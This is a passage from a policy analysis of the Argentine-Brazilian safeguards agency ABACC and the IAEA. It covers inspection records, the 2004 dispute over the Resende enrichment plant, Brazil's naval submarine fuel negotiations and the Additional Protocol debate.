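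The total for 2024 was unusually high because of the spent fuel transfers at Angra 2, but ABACC's annual report is inconsistent about the size of the increase. The Secretary's message puts the increase in inspection effort over 2023 at nearly 40 percent, while the summary puts it at 60 percent and uses 40 percent for the number of days inspectors were available.

ABACC reported 1,136 inspector-days for 2021, twice the figure for 2024, but the 2021 total included work before and after the inspections. It is probably more comparable to the 1,222 days on which inspectors were available in 2024. Marzo's figure for 2003 was 400 days, so the lower 2024 figure suggests that work at the plants has grown moderately.

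#### Unannounced inspections

Seventeen of the 112 inspections in 2024 were unannounced, 15 in Brazil and two in Argentina. Unannounced inspections made up a quarter of ABACC's inspections in Brazil but about 4 percent of those in Argentina. The difference probably has more to do with enrichment than with distrust of Brazil. Brazil has three of the five enrichment facilities, and by 2004 ABACC and the IAEA had agreed on arrangements for unannounced inspections at two enrichment facilities.

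The numbers show that unannounced inspections take place regularly, but not how often they surprised the operator. For each one, ABACC has to call an inspector away from a regular job in the other country, so the operator could hear about it beforehand.

#### The pandemic

ABACC reports that it completed its whole inspection plan in 2020, despite the travel restrictions, and again in 2021, including the short-notice and unannounced inspections. This is good evidence that the two governments were willing to keep the system going when they had an easy excuse to suspend it. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the inspections, because ABACC measured its performance against its own plan.

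#### Money and the division of work

In 2004 ABACC's annual budget was $3 million, excluding inspectors' salaries and equipment. Equipment had cost about $2 million since the agency began. Even with these expenses included, the cost was small for an inspectorate covering two national nuclear industries.

ABACC's annual report for 2024 contains neither a budget nor the number of days the IAEA spent inspecting the same plants, so its figures can't show how the two agencies divide the work. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 cameras, but that doesn't show who reviews the pictures. If the IAEA published its inspector-days for each plant, they would show how much of its own checking it has given up because ABACC is there.

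### What a clean record can prove

ABACC's Secretary wrote in the 2024 report that both countries had "complied with all the terms of the Bilateral Agreement". The report's summary says only that there was "no evidence of non-compliance". The summary's wording is better, because inspectors who find no evidence of cheating can conclude that a country complied only if they would probably have detected cheating.

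A clean inspection is stronger evidence that a country is not diverting uranium when the inspectors are more likely to catch diversions. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 percent chance of diversion. A clean inspection should reduce that estimate to about 1 percent if inspectors would catch 90 percent of diversions, but only to about 8 percent if they would catch 20 percent.

It is tempting to argue that more than thirty years without a reported violation show that the inspectors are good. But the record says almost nothing about that. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance of cheating in any year, and the inspectors are equally likely to be good ones, who catch 90 percent of violations, or poor ones, who catch 20 percent. The chance of a year without a detected violation is then

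good inspectors: 1 − 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.991

poor inspectors: 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998

Clean years are slightly more common with the poor inspectors, because they miss more. After thirty clean years, the probability that the inspectors are good has fallen from 50 percent to

0.991³⁰ / (0.991³⁰ + 0.998³⁰) = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.94) ≈ 45 percent

Good inspectors can also deter cheating. If they deterred all of it, every year would be clean, and the same calculation would give 1 / (1 + 0.94), or about 52 percent. So thirty clean years change the estimate by a few points at most, and whether they raise or lower it depends on how well inspections deter cheating. The record can't show how well they deter it, or whether either country ever wanted to cheat.

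The record shows that Argentina and Brazil have kept admitting each other's inspectors for more than three decades, and that ABACC and the IAEA can inspect together without interfering with each other's work. Regular access may serve the original purpose of reassuring the neighbour almost as much as the measurements do, because a sudden refusal would itself be a warning.

#### Learning from honest mistakes

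The number of honest mistakes inspectors find would be a better test of their work than the absence of violations. Every plant makes such mistakes, like mislabelling a drum or swapping two digits, and inspectors who find many of them are evidently looking. If ABACC and the IAEA searched separately and wrote down their findings before talking, they could compare their lists to estimate how many mistakes both had missed.

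Suppose ABACC found 40 mistakes and the IAEA found 30, with 24 on both lists. ABACC found 24 of the IAEA's 30, so it seems to catch about 80 percent of mistakes. The IAEA found 24 of ABACC's 40, so it seems to catch about 60 percent. If their failures are independent, both miss the same mistake 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, of the time. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 mistakes. Together they found 46, so they missed an estimated four.

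Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It misses mistakes that neither team could detect, so the true total could be higher than the estimate. It also measures how well inspectors find mistakes that nobody is hiding, whereas a cheat would try to conceal the evidence. It would still give the two agencies a measured detection rate for honest mistakes. ABACC's annual report for 2024 gives the number of seals, cameras and audits but not the number of discrepancies inspectors found and resolved.

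#### Where a disagreement would surface

ABACC's annual reports for 2021 and 2024 mention no anomaly and no disagreement with the IAEA, and both praise the coordination between the two agencies. The agencies may still have disagreed, because they have many chances to settle differences privately. In 2024 alone they held 28 technical meetings, some of them with the national authorities.

A more serious disagreement would probably reach the Liaison Committee, which ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23 reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025) describes as taking both political and technical decisions. At its October 2023 meeting, participants heard the results of the 2022 inspections, according to ABACC's *21st Meeting of the Liaison Committee (LC) of the Quadripartite Safeguards Agreement* (2023). ABACC hosted the 24th meeting in Rio on 3 November 2026, with the IAEA, both countries' nuclear regulators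 and both foreign ministries.

If the dispute were about what inspectors had found in a plant, the government responsible for that plant would be present when it was discussed. The two inspectorates could publish a short statement of how many findings they had disagreed about and how many of those disagreements they had since resolved. This would help outsiders judge whether they reach separate conclusions, and it wouldn't have to name the plants or reveal technical secrets.

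## Disputes over access: the Resende enrichment plant and submarine fuel

Brazil has twice had to negotiate publicly over what inspectors may see. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, and since 2021 it has been discussing how inspectors will check the fuel for a planned nuclear submarine. Both times it wanted to protect its technology from ABACC as well as from the IAEA. These cases should show whether two verifiers can get more access from a reluctant host than one could.

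### What Brazil hid, and why

The Resende plant belongs to INB, the state fuel company, and uses centrifuges that the Brazilian navy developed and built. Pipes connect the machines into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer uranium gas to the next.

IAEA inspectors who visited the unfinished plant in early 2004 found much of the equipment behind walls and coverings. The US-based Arms Control Association dates the open dispute to April, when Brazil barred inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge components and let them do little more than watch uranium arrive and leave. But talks about how to inspect Brazil's plants had already stopped in June 2003, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004).

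Brazil's stated reason was that the centrifuges were new, proprietary technology that industrial competitors would like to copy (Arms Control Association, 2005). This was plausible, since Brazil planned to sell enriched uranium abroad eventually (Morrison, *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*). The IAEA wanted a better view of the machines to be sure nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme. An anonymous Brazilian diplomat quoted in *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* replied that seeing them was "not indispensable", because inspectors could test the surroundings and the uranium going in and coming out. He also accused the IAEA of political motives.

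Both sides could cite the Quadripartite Agreement, which requires the IAEA to verify all nuclear material and also to respect technological secrets. If secrecy had prevented the IAEA from verifying the plant, its Board could have acted under Article 15. In practice, the dispute was therefore about how much the inspectors needed to see.

Some critics suspected that Brazil was hiding the origin of its centrifuge design. The dispute coincided with revelations about the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold centrifuge technology to Iran and others. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports persistent rumours that the machines copied either a Pakistani design or a German one from Urenco, the European enrichment company. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, from the Wisconsin Project,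 an American group that follows weapons proliferation, cites evidence that Brazil had help from a centrifuge expert named Schaab, whom prosecutors wanted for selling blueprints to Iraq. Inspectors who saw the machines might have recognised Urenco's design.

None of this proves that Brazil copied anything. A copied centrifuge would enrich uranium for reactors just as well as an original, so the suspicion concerns Brazil's honesty about its suppliers more than any plan for a bomb. But the dispute does show that a host can have a reason for secrecy other than the one it gives, and inspectors facing a panel can't tell which reason is the real one.

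### How many weapons the plant could have supplied

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The Wisconsin Project estimated Brazil's weapons potential by assuming that the first cascade would provide 20,000 SWU a year and that a bomb would need 16 kg of uranium enriched to about 93 percent. By the standard formula, producing one kilogram of such uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 SWU if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. One bomb would then take about 3,200 SWU (16 × 200), so the cascade could supply enough uranium for about six bombs a year (20,000 / 3,200).

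The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Starting material | Highly enriched uranium per bomb | SWU per bomb | Bombs a year from 20,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 16 kg | 3,200 | About 6 |
| Natural uranium | 27 kg (one significant quantity) | 5,400 | About 4 |
| Reactor fuel at 4 percent | 16 kg | 1,100 | About 18 |

The last row is the most worrying, because a plant that makes reactor fuel will have a stock of it. But all three rows assume that Brazil would use the whole cascade for weapons. Brazil would first have to reconnect the machines or pass the same gas through them several times, since a cascade built to produce uranium enriched to 4 percent can't reach 93 percent in one pass.

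The assumed capacity also looks too high in hindsight. By 2018 the plant had seven cascades, which together could supply about half the fuel for Angra 1, the smaller of Brazil's two power reactors. A reactor of that size needs very roughly 80,000 SWU a year, so the seven cascades had a combined capacity of perhaps 40,000, an average of less than 6,000 each. A first cascade with that capacity could have enriched enough natural uranium for fewer than two bombs a year.

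Brazil's foreign ministry replied in a note, which Agência Brasil (2004) reported in April, that the constitution allowed only peaceful nuclear activity and that Brazil had complied with ABACC and IAEA safeguards since 1994. This was a reasonable answer to people who compared Brazil with Iran, but it couldn't settle the argument about the new plant's capacity, because a good record at older plants doesn't show what a new cascade can do. Outsiders had to guess the capacity partly because Brazil was hiding the centrifuges that determined it.

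### ABACC settled first

While the IAEA's talks with Brazil were suspended, ABACC made its own agreement. According to ABACC's *2004 Annual Report* (2004), its Secretariat and Brazil agreed in September 2003 on an approach for inspecting the plant. ABACC's Commission then asked a group of specialists in sensitive facilities to review the approach. The group met in February 2004 and recommended additional measures, which the Commission approved in April and Brazil accepted as an annex.

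| Date | ABACC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | | Talks with Brazil stop |
| September 2003 | Agrees an approach with Brazil | |
| February 2004 | Specialists recommend additional measures | |
| April 2004 | Commission approves the measures | Inspectors can't see many of the components |
| September 2004 | Takes part in talks in Vienna | Talks with Brazil resume |
| October 2004 | | Inspectors see pipes and valves |
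| November 2004 | Tests photographs with the IAEA | Accepts an inspection arrangement |

ABACC therefore asked Brazil for more than its own Secretariat had first accepted, and Brazil granted it. This is the best evidence that ABACC pressed its host country at all. But neither ABACC's original approach nor the additional measures seem to have given inspectors a full view of the centrifuges, since the talks that autumn were still about how to check the design without such a view.

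ABACC's position in those talks was unusual because it was considering, as a verifier, a proposal that it had probably helped Brazil prepare. Before the talks resumed, it appears to have worked with Brazil on a procedure for applying the safeguards approach, especially during unannounced inspections. Brazil then presented its proposal to the IAEA and ABACC in Vienna.

Three IAEA experts came to Resende in October. Brazil offered to let them see the centrifuges' pipes and valves while panels about two metres high hid the rest. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the dispute had been holding up the plant's operations, which gave Brazil a strong reason to compromise. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that Odair Dias Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, told reporters the two sides had agreed on the details of the visit. Gonçalves was speaking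 for the country under inspection, but he was also one of the four members of ABACC's Commission, which had approved ABACC's approach to the plant six months earlier.

In November ABACC and the IAEA visited the plant together and approved a method that used photographs to check the first cascade against its declared design. MercoPress (2004) reported that Brazil could then enrich small amounts of uranium for six to eight months while it made final adjustments. The plant officially opened in May 2006.

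ABACC says its approach was the basis of the negotiations with the IAEA from the beginning. If so, its early agreement with Brazil gave the IAEA a draft to work from. It may also have made it harder for the IAEA to ask for more, because Brazil could answer that another inspectorate had studied the plant and found a limited view sufficient.

### Checking a plant without seeing the machines

The publicly known parts of the arrangement are tests on the uranium and the surroundings, a view of the pipes and valves, photographs for checking the design, and unannounced inspections. Together they can detect a good deal, because a centrifuge plant has to obey simple arithmetic. Suppose it takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and makes fuel at 4 percent, leaving waste at 0.3 percent. Both the uranium and the uranium-235 have to balance, apart from small losses:

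uranium: 10,000 kg in = 1,111 kg of fuel + 8,889 kg of waste

uranium-235: 71.1 kg in = 44.4 kg in the fuel + 26.7 kg in the waste

An inspector can weigh and sample the cylinders without going near a centrifuge. If somebody removed 100 kg of the fuel, both balances would be wrong. The Brazilian diplomat was therefore right that inspectors can detect the diversion of declared uranium without seeing the centrifuges.

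Enrichment to weapon grade would also be difficult to hide, because wipe samples would probably pick up the particles it left. Seeing the pipes and valves would help inspectors detect it, because an operator would probably have to change the connections to pass gas through the cascade again.

The arrangement is weakest if the operator brings in undeclared natural uranium and enriches it to the usual 4 percent. The declared uranium would still balance, and the particles would look the same as those from legitimate production. To catch this, an inspector could compare the separative work the plant has done with the amount it is able to do. The 1,111 kg of fuel took about 5,900 SWU. If the cascades could provide 8,000 SWU a year, the operator would have 2,100 SWU to spare, enough to make about 400 kg of undeclared fuel.

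To make this comparison, an inspector needs to know the plant's capacity, and seeing the centrifuges would help most with that. An expert who can see them can count them and estimate each one's capacity from its length and width. When panels hide them, she has to rely much more on what the operator has declared. This leaves a real but fairly narrow gap in verification, because to exploit it Brazil would still need a secret supply of natural uranium and a second, undeclared plant to enrich the 4 percent material further.

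Unannounced inspections reduce the gap, since an operator feeding in undeclared uranium has to connect the cylinders somewhere. ABACC made four in Brazil in 2004. Fixed panels may help, because they let Brazil protect its secrets and still admit inspectors quickly. If the staff had to cover the centrifuges before every visit, they would need time to prepare, and the inspectors would lose the advantage of surprise.

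Photographs are a better substitute for direct sight when the inspectors choose what to photograph. A picture can then confirm the number of machines and how the pipes connect them, whereas an operator who makes the choice can limit what the inspectors see. ABACC and the IAEA approved the same method on the same visit, so any weakness in it affects both of them.

### What Article 13 allows

Nuclear submarines create a more serious access problem because their fuel spends months at sea in reactors that no navy wants inspectors to study. When Argentina and Brazil gave up nuclear explosions, they insisted on keeping the right to nuclear propulsion. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement therefore allows either country, under special procedures, to use safeguarded uranium to power vehicles, including submarines and prototypes.

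Suppose Brazil's navy wants to load a submarine with 500 kg of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. (The figures are invented.) Under Article 13, in the Centre for International Law's text, Brazil first informs the IAEA through ABACC. It must make clear that this use doesn't conflict with its other commitments to the IAEA, and that nobody will use the uranium for an explosive device while the special procedures apply.

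Brazil and the IAEA then make an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, when the special procedures begin and end. The procedures might begin when the fuel leaves the factory and end when it comes out of the submarine. While they apply, Brazil must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uranium in the programme and of any exports. Once the fuel enters another nuclear activity, such as reprocessing, the normal safeguards apply again.

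The arrangement may cover only timing, procedures and reporting. Article 13 rules out "any approval or classified knowledge" of the military activity, so Brazil doesn't have to disclose how the reactor works or where the submarine has been. But these secrets are hard to separate from the accounting. A reactor burns more uranium-235 the harder and longer it runs, so anyone who measured the fuel before and after use could estimate how much the submarine had been at sea. Even the composition of the used fuel, which the IAEA needs for its accounts, could be militarily sensitive.

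While the fuel is in the submarine, the IAEA might know only what Brazil tells it. If Brazil reported 500 kg but had removed 50 kg before loading the reactor, the IAEA wouldn't discover this from the reports. The negotiators therefore have to decide how inspectors can measure the fuel before loading and later verify that it stayed in the reactor. A seal on the reactor might be enough if an inspector could check it without learning too much about the submarine.

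Other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a similar provision in Article 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, which allows a state to take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons. Article 13 of the Four-Party Agreement replaces this with special procedures, so Brazil can argue that its submarine fuel will remain under safeguards throughout. That gives inspectors a better starting point, but how much better depends on what the procedures contain.

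ABACC's formal role is small. Brazil has to send its notice through ABACC, but the arrangement is between Brazil and the IAEA, so Article 13 gives ABACC no power to block it or insist on stricter terms.

### The negotiation since 2021

Brazil wrote to the IAEA on 10 December 2021 to start discussions, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023). It sent a proposal in May 2022, and Brazil, the IAEA and ABACC began talks the next day. According to *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), Brazil then identified the technology it considered classified and gave its view of how safeguards could work. The IAEA visited the facilities and, in November 2022, presented a counter-proposal adapted to protect sensitive information.

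Most progress since then has been on a prototype reactor on land at Iperó, the site that President Alfonsín visited in 1988. Brazil is building it to test the reactor and propulsion system before putting them into a submarine. In September 2024, Brazil gave the IAEA and ABACC the updated design information they had requested. That month, inspectors also tested a procedure that Brazil and the two agencies had developed together to check the building against its design without exposing secrets.

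According to the IAEA report, ABACC forwards Brazil's information to the IAEA, takes part in the talks and inspects the prototype alongside IAEA inspectors. ABACC also requested the updated design information in its own right. But the report attributes the proposals for safeguards measures to Brazil and the IAEA, and mentions no separate proposal from ABACC and no disagreement between the two inspectorates.

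The IAEA has also obtained a small but useful piece of information from a source other than Brazil or ABACC. After reports in March 2024 that France would continue to help with the submarines, the IAEA wrote to the French government, which has its own reporting duties under an Additional Protocol. France answered that its cooperation, which began in 2008, concerned the conventional parts of the submarines, and it promised to keep reporting anything its legal obligations covered.

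By November 2025 the work had sped up. Shimizu's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025) welcomed, on Japan's behalf, "accelerated" technical discussions and regular checks of the design. But the final terms remained open. Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear* (2026) reports that the talks with the IAEA have no deadline. Some people at the IAEA have suggested that Brazil accept an Additional Protocol. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, opposes the idea and argues in a March 2026 interview in the same article that Brazil can't make concessions that would compromise its defence.

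The navy hopes to run the prototype within five years, start building the hull in 2027 and launch the submarine in 2037, thirteen years later than its original target. Rabello blames the delays on irregular funding and warns that the date could slip again. This schedule gives the navy time to bargain, but inspectors need an answer well before the launch, because the prototype also falls under Article 13 and will need fuel years before the submarine does.

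Brazil can fairly say that it already allows more access than many navies would. In a working paper circulated by the United Nations, it points out that the IAEA's Director General and head of safeguards have both visited the programme's facilities since 2021, and that the IAEA has found no sign of diversion of declared material in any year. The fuel will come from Brazilian plants that ABACC and the IAEA already inspect, so both should know how much uranium goes into it.

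#### What the Board may decide

The IAEA's Director General has promised to send the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", but it isn't obvious what this means. Under Article 13, the arrangement can't involve approval of the military activity, and a government could take this to mean that the Board may only note the result. But the Board could assess the inspection terms without judging whether Brazil should have submarines, and it could reject a plan that leaves the IAEA unable to verify the fuel.

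The distinction matters because ABACC can't do this job. If Brazil and the IAEA's staff settled on weak terms, the Board would be the only body in the process with both a reason and the authority to object. Argentina could complain as a neighbour and ABACC partner, but it has the same right to nuclear propulsion and might want similar terms one day.

### Australia and South Korea

Australia is negotiating a similar arrangement without a regional inspectorate. It plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its defence partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) shows that Australia and the IAEA still had no agreement under Article 14. Any agreement they reach will also go to the Board.

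| | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement | Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement |
| Source of the reactor and fuel | Brazil | AUKUS partners |
| Verifiers | ABACC and the IAEA | The IAEA |
| Final step | The IAEA's Board | The IAEA's Board |

The IAEA had access in both Australia and Brazil before reaching an agreement with either. In May 2023 it visited an Australian naval base and checked the site where Australia plans to build submarines, according to the IAEA (2024). Inspectors can therefore get early access to a submarine programme without ABACC's help. The comparison is imperfect because Australia will get its submarine fuel from its AUKUS partners, while Brazil has to give inspectors access to the whole chain from enrichment to reactor.

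Australia also has an interest in how the IAEA treats Brazil. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna discussed Brazil's programme and welcomed the cooperation with ABACC. It also defended the right of states to talk to the IAEA in confidence, and opposed "parallel processes" that might expose the IAEA's staff to political pressure. China, which has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda, wants more discussion among governments. Confidential talks probably make it easier for a navy to explain what it needs to hide, but they also mean that other countries will see the terms only after Brazil or Australia has settled them with the IAEA.

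In September 2026, the IAEA's Director General told the Board that South Korea had also formally asked for consultations under Article 14, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). South Korea aims to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, possibly before Brazil. The first country to agree on an arrangement with the IAEA will set a precedent for the others, so a concession to Brazil could weaken inspections well beyond South America.

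### Whether ABACC was a shield or a mediator

There is a good case that ABACC protected Brazil at Resende. It agreed on an inspection approach while the IAEA's talks were suspended, and Brazil then cited its compliance with ABACC's safeguards when foreigners raised doubts. A senior Brazilian official helped supervise ABACC while he defended Brazil's position in public. This could weaken the IAEA's negotiating position without anyone acting dishonestly, because an inspectorate that two governments own may be quicker to accept that a government's secret is worth protecting.

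The case for ABACC as a mediator is that its specialists persuaded Brazil to accept additional measures, and its approach gave the IAEA and Brazil something to discuss when they met again. Within about two months of resuming talks, all three parties had accepted a method that allowed the plant to begin work under inspection. Without ABACC, the IAEA might have won a better view of the centrifuges, but the dispute might also have lasted longer and become a test of national pride.

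The record doesn't show whether the IAEA would have obtained more by itself, so it can't settle which reading is right. Brazil wanted to start the plant, which gave the IAEA leverage, but the Brazilian navy had guarded its centrifuges since the secret programme of the 1980s and was unlikely to give in completely. ABACC looks more like a mediator that leaned towards Brazil, its host, than a shield. It asked for more than Brazil had first agreed to, but there is no evidence that it ever demanded to see the centrifuges.

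Either way, the result was disappointing for independent verification, because the panels blocked both inspectorates' view. ABACC and the IAEA therefore share an uncertainty about the plant's capacity that a second set of inspectors doesn't reduce. The submarine could create the same problem if both agencies had to rely on one seal or one declared figure for the fuel.

ABACC's cross-inspection rule may make such a barrier harder to remove. The inspectors it sends to Resende are Argentine. They have the best reason to look for a Brazilian weapon, but Argentina also has its own enrichment programme and could use Brazil's centrifuge technology. Brazil might find it easier to admit an IAEA inspector from a country with no enrichment industry behind the panels. If it let even one such inspector count and measure the centrifuges, under a strict duty of secrecy, the IAEA could compare its own estimate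 of the plant's capacity with the declared figure.

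## How outsiders judge the arrangement: the Additional Protocol and the comparison with Euratom

To misuse the centrifuges behind the panels at Resende, Brazil would need a secret supply of natural uranium and a second, undeclared plant. ABACC and the IAEA could easily miss such a plant because they spend most of their time on declared material. The IAEA addresses this problem with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens its access. Neither Argentina nor Brazil has one, and both governments present their joint system as sufficient assurance. The IAEA gives them no credit for that system in its yearly conclusions, but the main exporters of nuclear technology gave them partial credit in 2011.

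### What the Additional Protocol adds

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it on a site that the IAEA regularly inspected. The IAEA's Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it has to report more and open more places to inspectors.

| Subject | Under the Quadripartite Agreement | With an Additional Protocol |
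|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | No regular reports on mines | Location, status and yearly capacity |
| Making centrifuges | No reports | Where the work takes place and on what scale |
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | No reports | A description of work that the government funds or controls |
| Other buildings on a nuclear site | Routine access only to agreed points | A description of each building, and access at short notice |
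| Places the state hasn't declared | A special inspection, which needs the state's agreement or pressure from the Board | Access to take environmental samples at a place the IAEA names |

Inspectors still can't go wherever they like. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there. The state may hide commercial secrets and sensitive technology, so the panels at Resende could probably stay. If it can't admit inspectors to a place they have named, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, perhaps by letting them take samples next door.

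The reports on mines and centrifuge workshops matter most for Brazil, because they cover the two things a secret enrichment programme would need. If a workshop could build 1,000 centrifuges a year but the declared plants had received only 300, the IAEA would have good reason to ask how the workshop had used the rest of its capacity. At present Brazil has no duty to tell the IAEA where such a workshop is.

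Wider access can improve the chance of finding a secret plant more than extra inspectorates can, because a second inspectorate helps little if it isn't allowed to look in the right place. If two independent inspectorates each had a 5 percent chance of finding the plant (the percentages here are invented), their combined chance would be only about 10 percent. If the Protocol raised the IAEA's chance to 30 percent, the IAEA alone would be about three times as likely to find it as the two weaker inspectorates together. Matching that would take seven of the weaker inspectorates (1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30).

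Two cases in the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) show the difference the Additional Protocol makes. Syria had an ordinary safeguards agreement and no Additional Protocol when Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007. The IAEA still thinks it very likely that the building was a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. In Iran, inspectors used the Protocol's right of "complementary access" to visit three places that Iran had not declared, and found man-made uranium particles. Iran was then applying the Protocol without having ratified it, and stopped in 2021.

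The Iranian case also shows a limit of the Protocol, because the IAEA needed information from outside Iran's declarations to choose those places. With a Protocol in Brazil, the IAEA could visit a suspicious building quickly, but it would first need a reason to suspect it.

### What the IAEA concludes each year

The IAEA's staff publish an annual Safeguards Statement that groups countries by the agreements they have in force. Most countries can receive one of two conclusions, and which one they received for 2023 depended on whether the IAEA could reach a finding about undeclared activity.

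| Agreements in force | Countries | The IAEA found no sign of | Material that stayed in peaceful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 74 | Diversion, misuse of declared plants, or undeclared material or activities anywhere | All nuclear material |
| The same, evaluation still going on | 62 | Diversion or misuse of declared plants | Declared nuclear material |
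| Comprehensive safeguards only | 45 | Diversion or misuse of declared plants | Declared nuclear material |

Argentina and Brazil belong in the last row, for which the IAEA concludes only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". According to the background text, without the Protocol's measures the IAEA "is not able to provide credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material".

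The IAEA still looks for secret plants in countries without a Protocol, using satellite pictures, environmental samples and information from third parties, and it would have to include any sign of one in the Statement. A reader can therefore infer that the IAEA knew of no such sign in Argentina or Brazil. But this is weak evidence that neither country had a secret plant, because a search with few tools would often miss one.

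ABACC's involvement doesn't change the wording of the IAEA's conclusion. The table has no separate row for countries with a second inspectorate, so Brazil gets the same sentence as a country that only the IAEA inspects. The IAEA bases its conclusions on its own verification and findings, which leaves little room to credit anyone else's. ABACC's inspections can still help the IAEA reach its conclusion about declared material, but they can't extend that conclusion beyond declared material.

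In 2023 the IAEA drew the wider conclusion for Chile, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay, but not for their neighbours Argentina and Brazil. It also did so for South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons and gave them up. Most of the countries that received the conclusion have far less nuclear industry than Brazil, so the IAEA had much less to check.

A country that signs an Additional Protocol may wait years for the IAEA's broader conclusion. Mexico has a Protocol, but its evaluation was unfinished in 2023, so the IAEA reached the same conclusion about it as about Brazil. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries, including Morocco for the first time. The number was still 75 for 2025, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service.

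The wider conclusion also allows the IAEA to inspect a country's declared plants less often or less intensively, because the agency is more confident that the country has no secret activities. The IAEA applied these "integrated safeguards" in 70 countries during 2023. Brazil and Argentina have less to gain from them than other countries do, because the Quadripartite Agreement already lets the IAEA reduce its inspections on account of ABACC's work.

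### Why Argentina and Brazil have refused

The two governments have a sound legal argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, not an Additional Protocol. The official account of ABACC that the United Nations circulated in 2025 points out that the Quadripartite Agreement fulfils their treaty obligations, which the IAEA formally accepted in the 1990s. But a country can meet all its legal obligations and still leave other countries unsure whether it has a secret nuclear plant.

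Their other argument is that ABACC gives assurance that an ordinary safeguards agreement doesn't. Marzo (2025) told a meeting in April 2025 that the IAEA has to take ABACC's findings into account. Argentine inspectors also know the nuclear industry, spend time in Brazilian plants and have a national interest in noticing anything odd. A secret Brazilian programme would plausibly be harder to hide from them than from strangers, because engineers talk to each other and might notice if a good centrifuge designer suddenly stopped coming to work.

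History gives this argument little support. Brazil did not learn that Argentina could enrich uranium until Argentina told it in 1983. ABACC didn't exist then, so its inspectors might do better now. But they visit declared plants, and ABACC has not reported finding a hidden one, so its record doesn't show that the contacts give warning of secret work.

Brazil also objects on principle. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) questions whether this is the main reason for either country. Although both countries rejected the Protocol, their aims differed, according to Costa's University of Brasília dissertation on the years 1995 to 2008. Brazil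 came to care most about technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina wanted access to foreign markets.

Costa's distinction suggests that Argentina would be easier than Brazil to persuade to accept an Additional Protocol, since buyers and suppliers of nuclear technology tend to favor them. Brazil's navy has more to protect, because a Protocol would require it to disclose where it makes its centrifuges.

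#### Whether anything changed in 2025 and 2026

There is no public sign that Argentina or Brazil accepted an Additional Protocol in 2025 or 2026, or promised to. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* list the Quadripartite Agreement as Argentina's safeguards agreement, but list no Additional Protocol to it. In Brazil, the admiral who runs the naval nuclear programme spoke against one in March 2026.

Argentina offers the best opportunity for a change. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States expires on 16 October 2027, and American law requires such an agreement before a company can export a reactor. Officials met in Washington in February 2026, and the Argentine government says the two sides finished drafting a replacement there. The government wants to sign it before the end of the year, according to El Litoral's *El Gobierno prepara la firma sobre un acuerdo de cooperación nuclear*.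 The US Congress then has 90 days of session to review the text.

Río Negro's *Argentina y Estados Unidos fortalecen su alianza nuclear estratégica en Washington* reports that both delegations stressed the importance of stronger IAEA safeguards, but does not mention an Additional Protocol. If the United States had made signing one a condition, Argentina could hardly have done so without weakening Brazil's position, because Brazil would then have been the only ABACC member without one.

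Foreign pressure for Additional Protocols continues. In its June 2026 statement the European Union called them indispensable, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear policies, recommends that Argentina conclude one. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has been more diplomatic. In 2021 he called for a safeguards approach that would match the growth of both countries' nuclear programmes. On a later visit to ABACC's headquarters, he said the organisation's importance "will only grow" as Brazil moves towards nuclear submarines (World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*). The two remarks are compatible, since an IAEA chief can value ABACC as a partner and still want more access than the Quadripartite Agreement gives him.

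### The suppliers' exception of 2011

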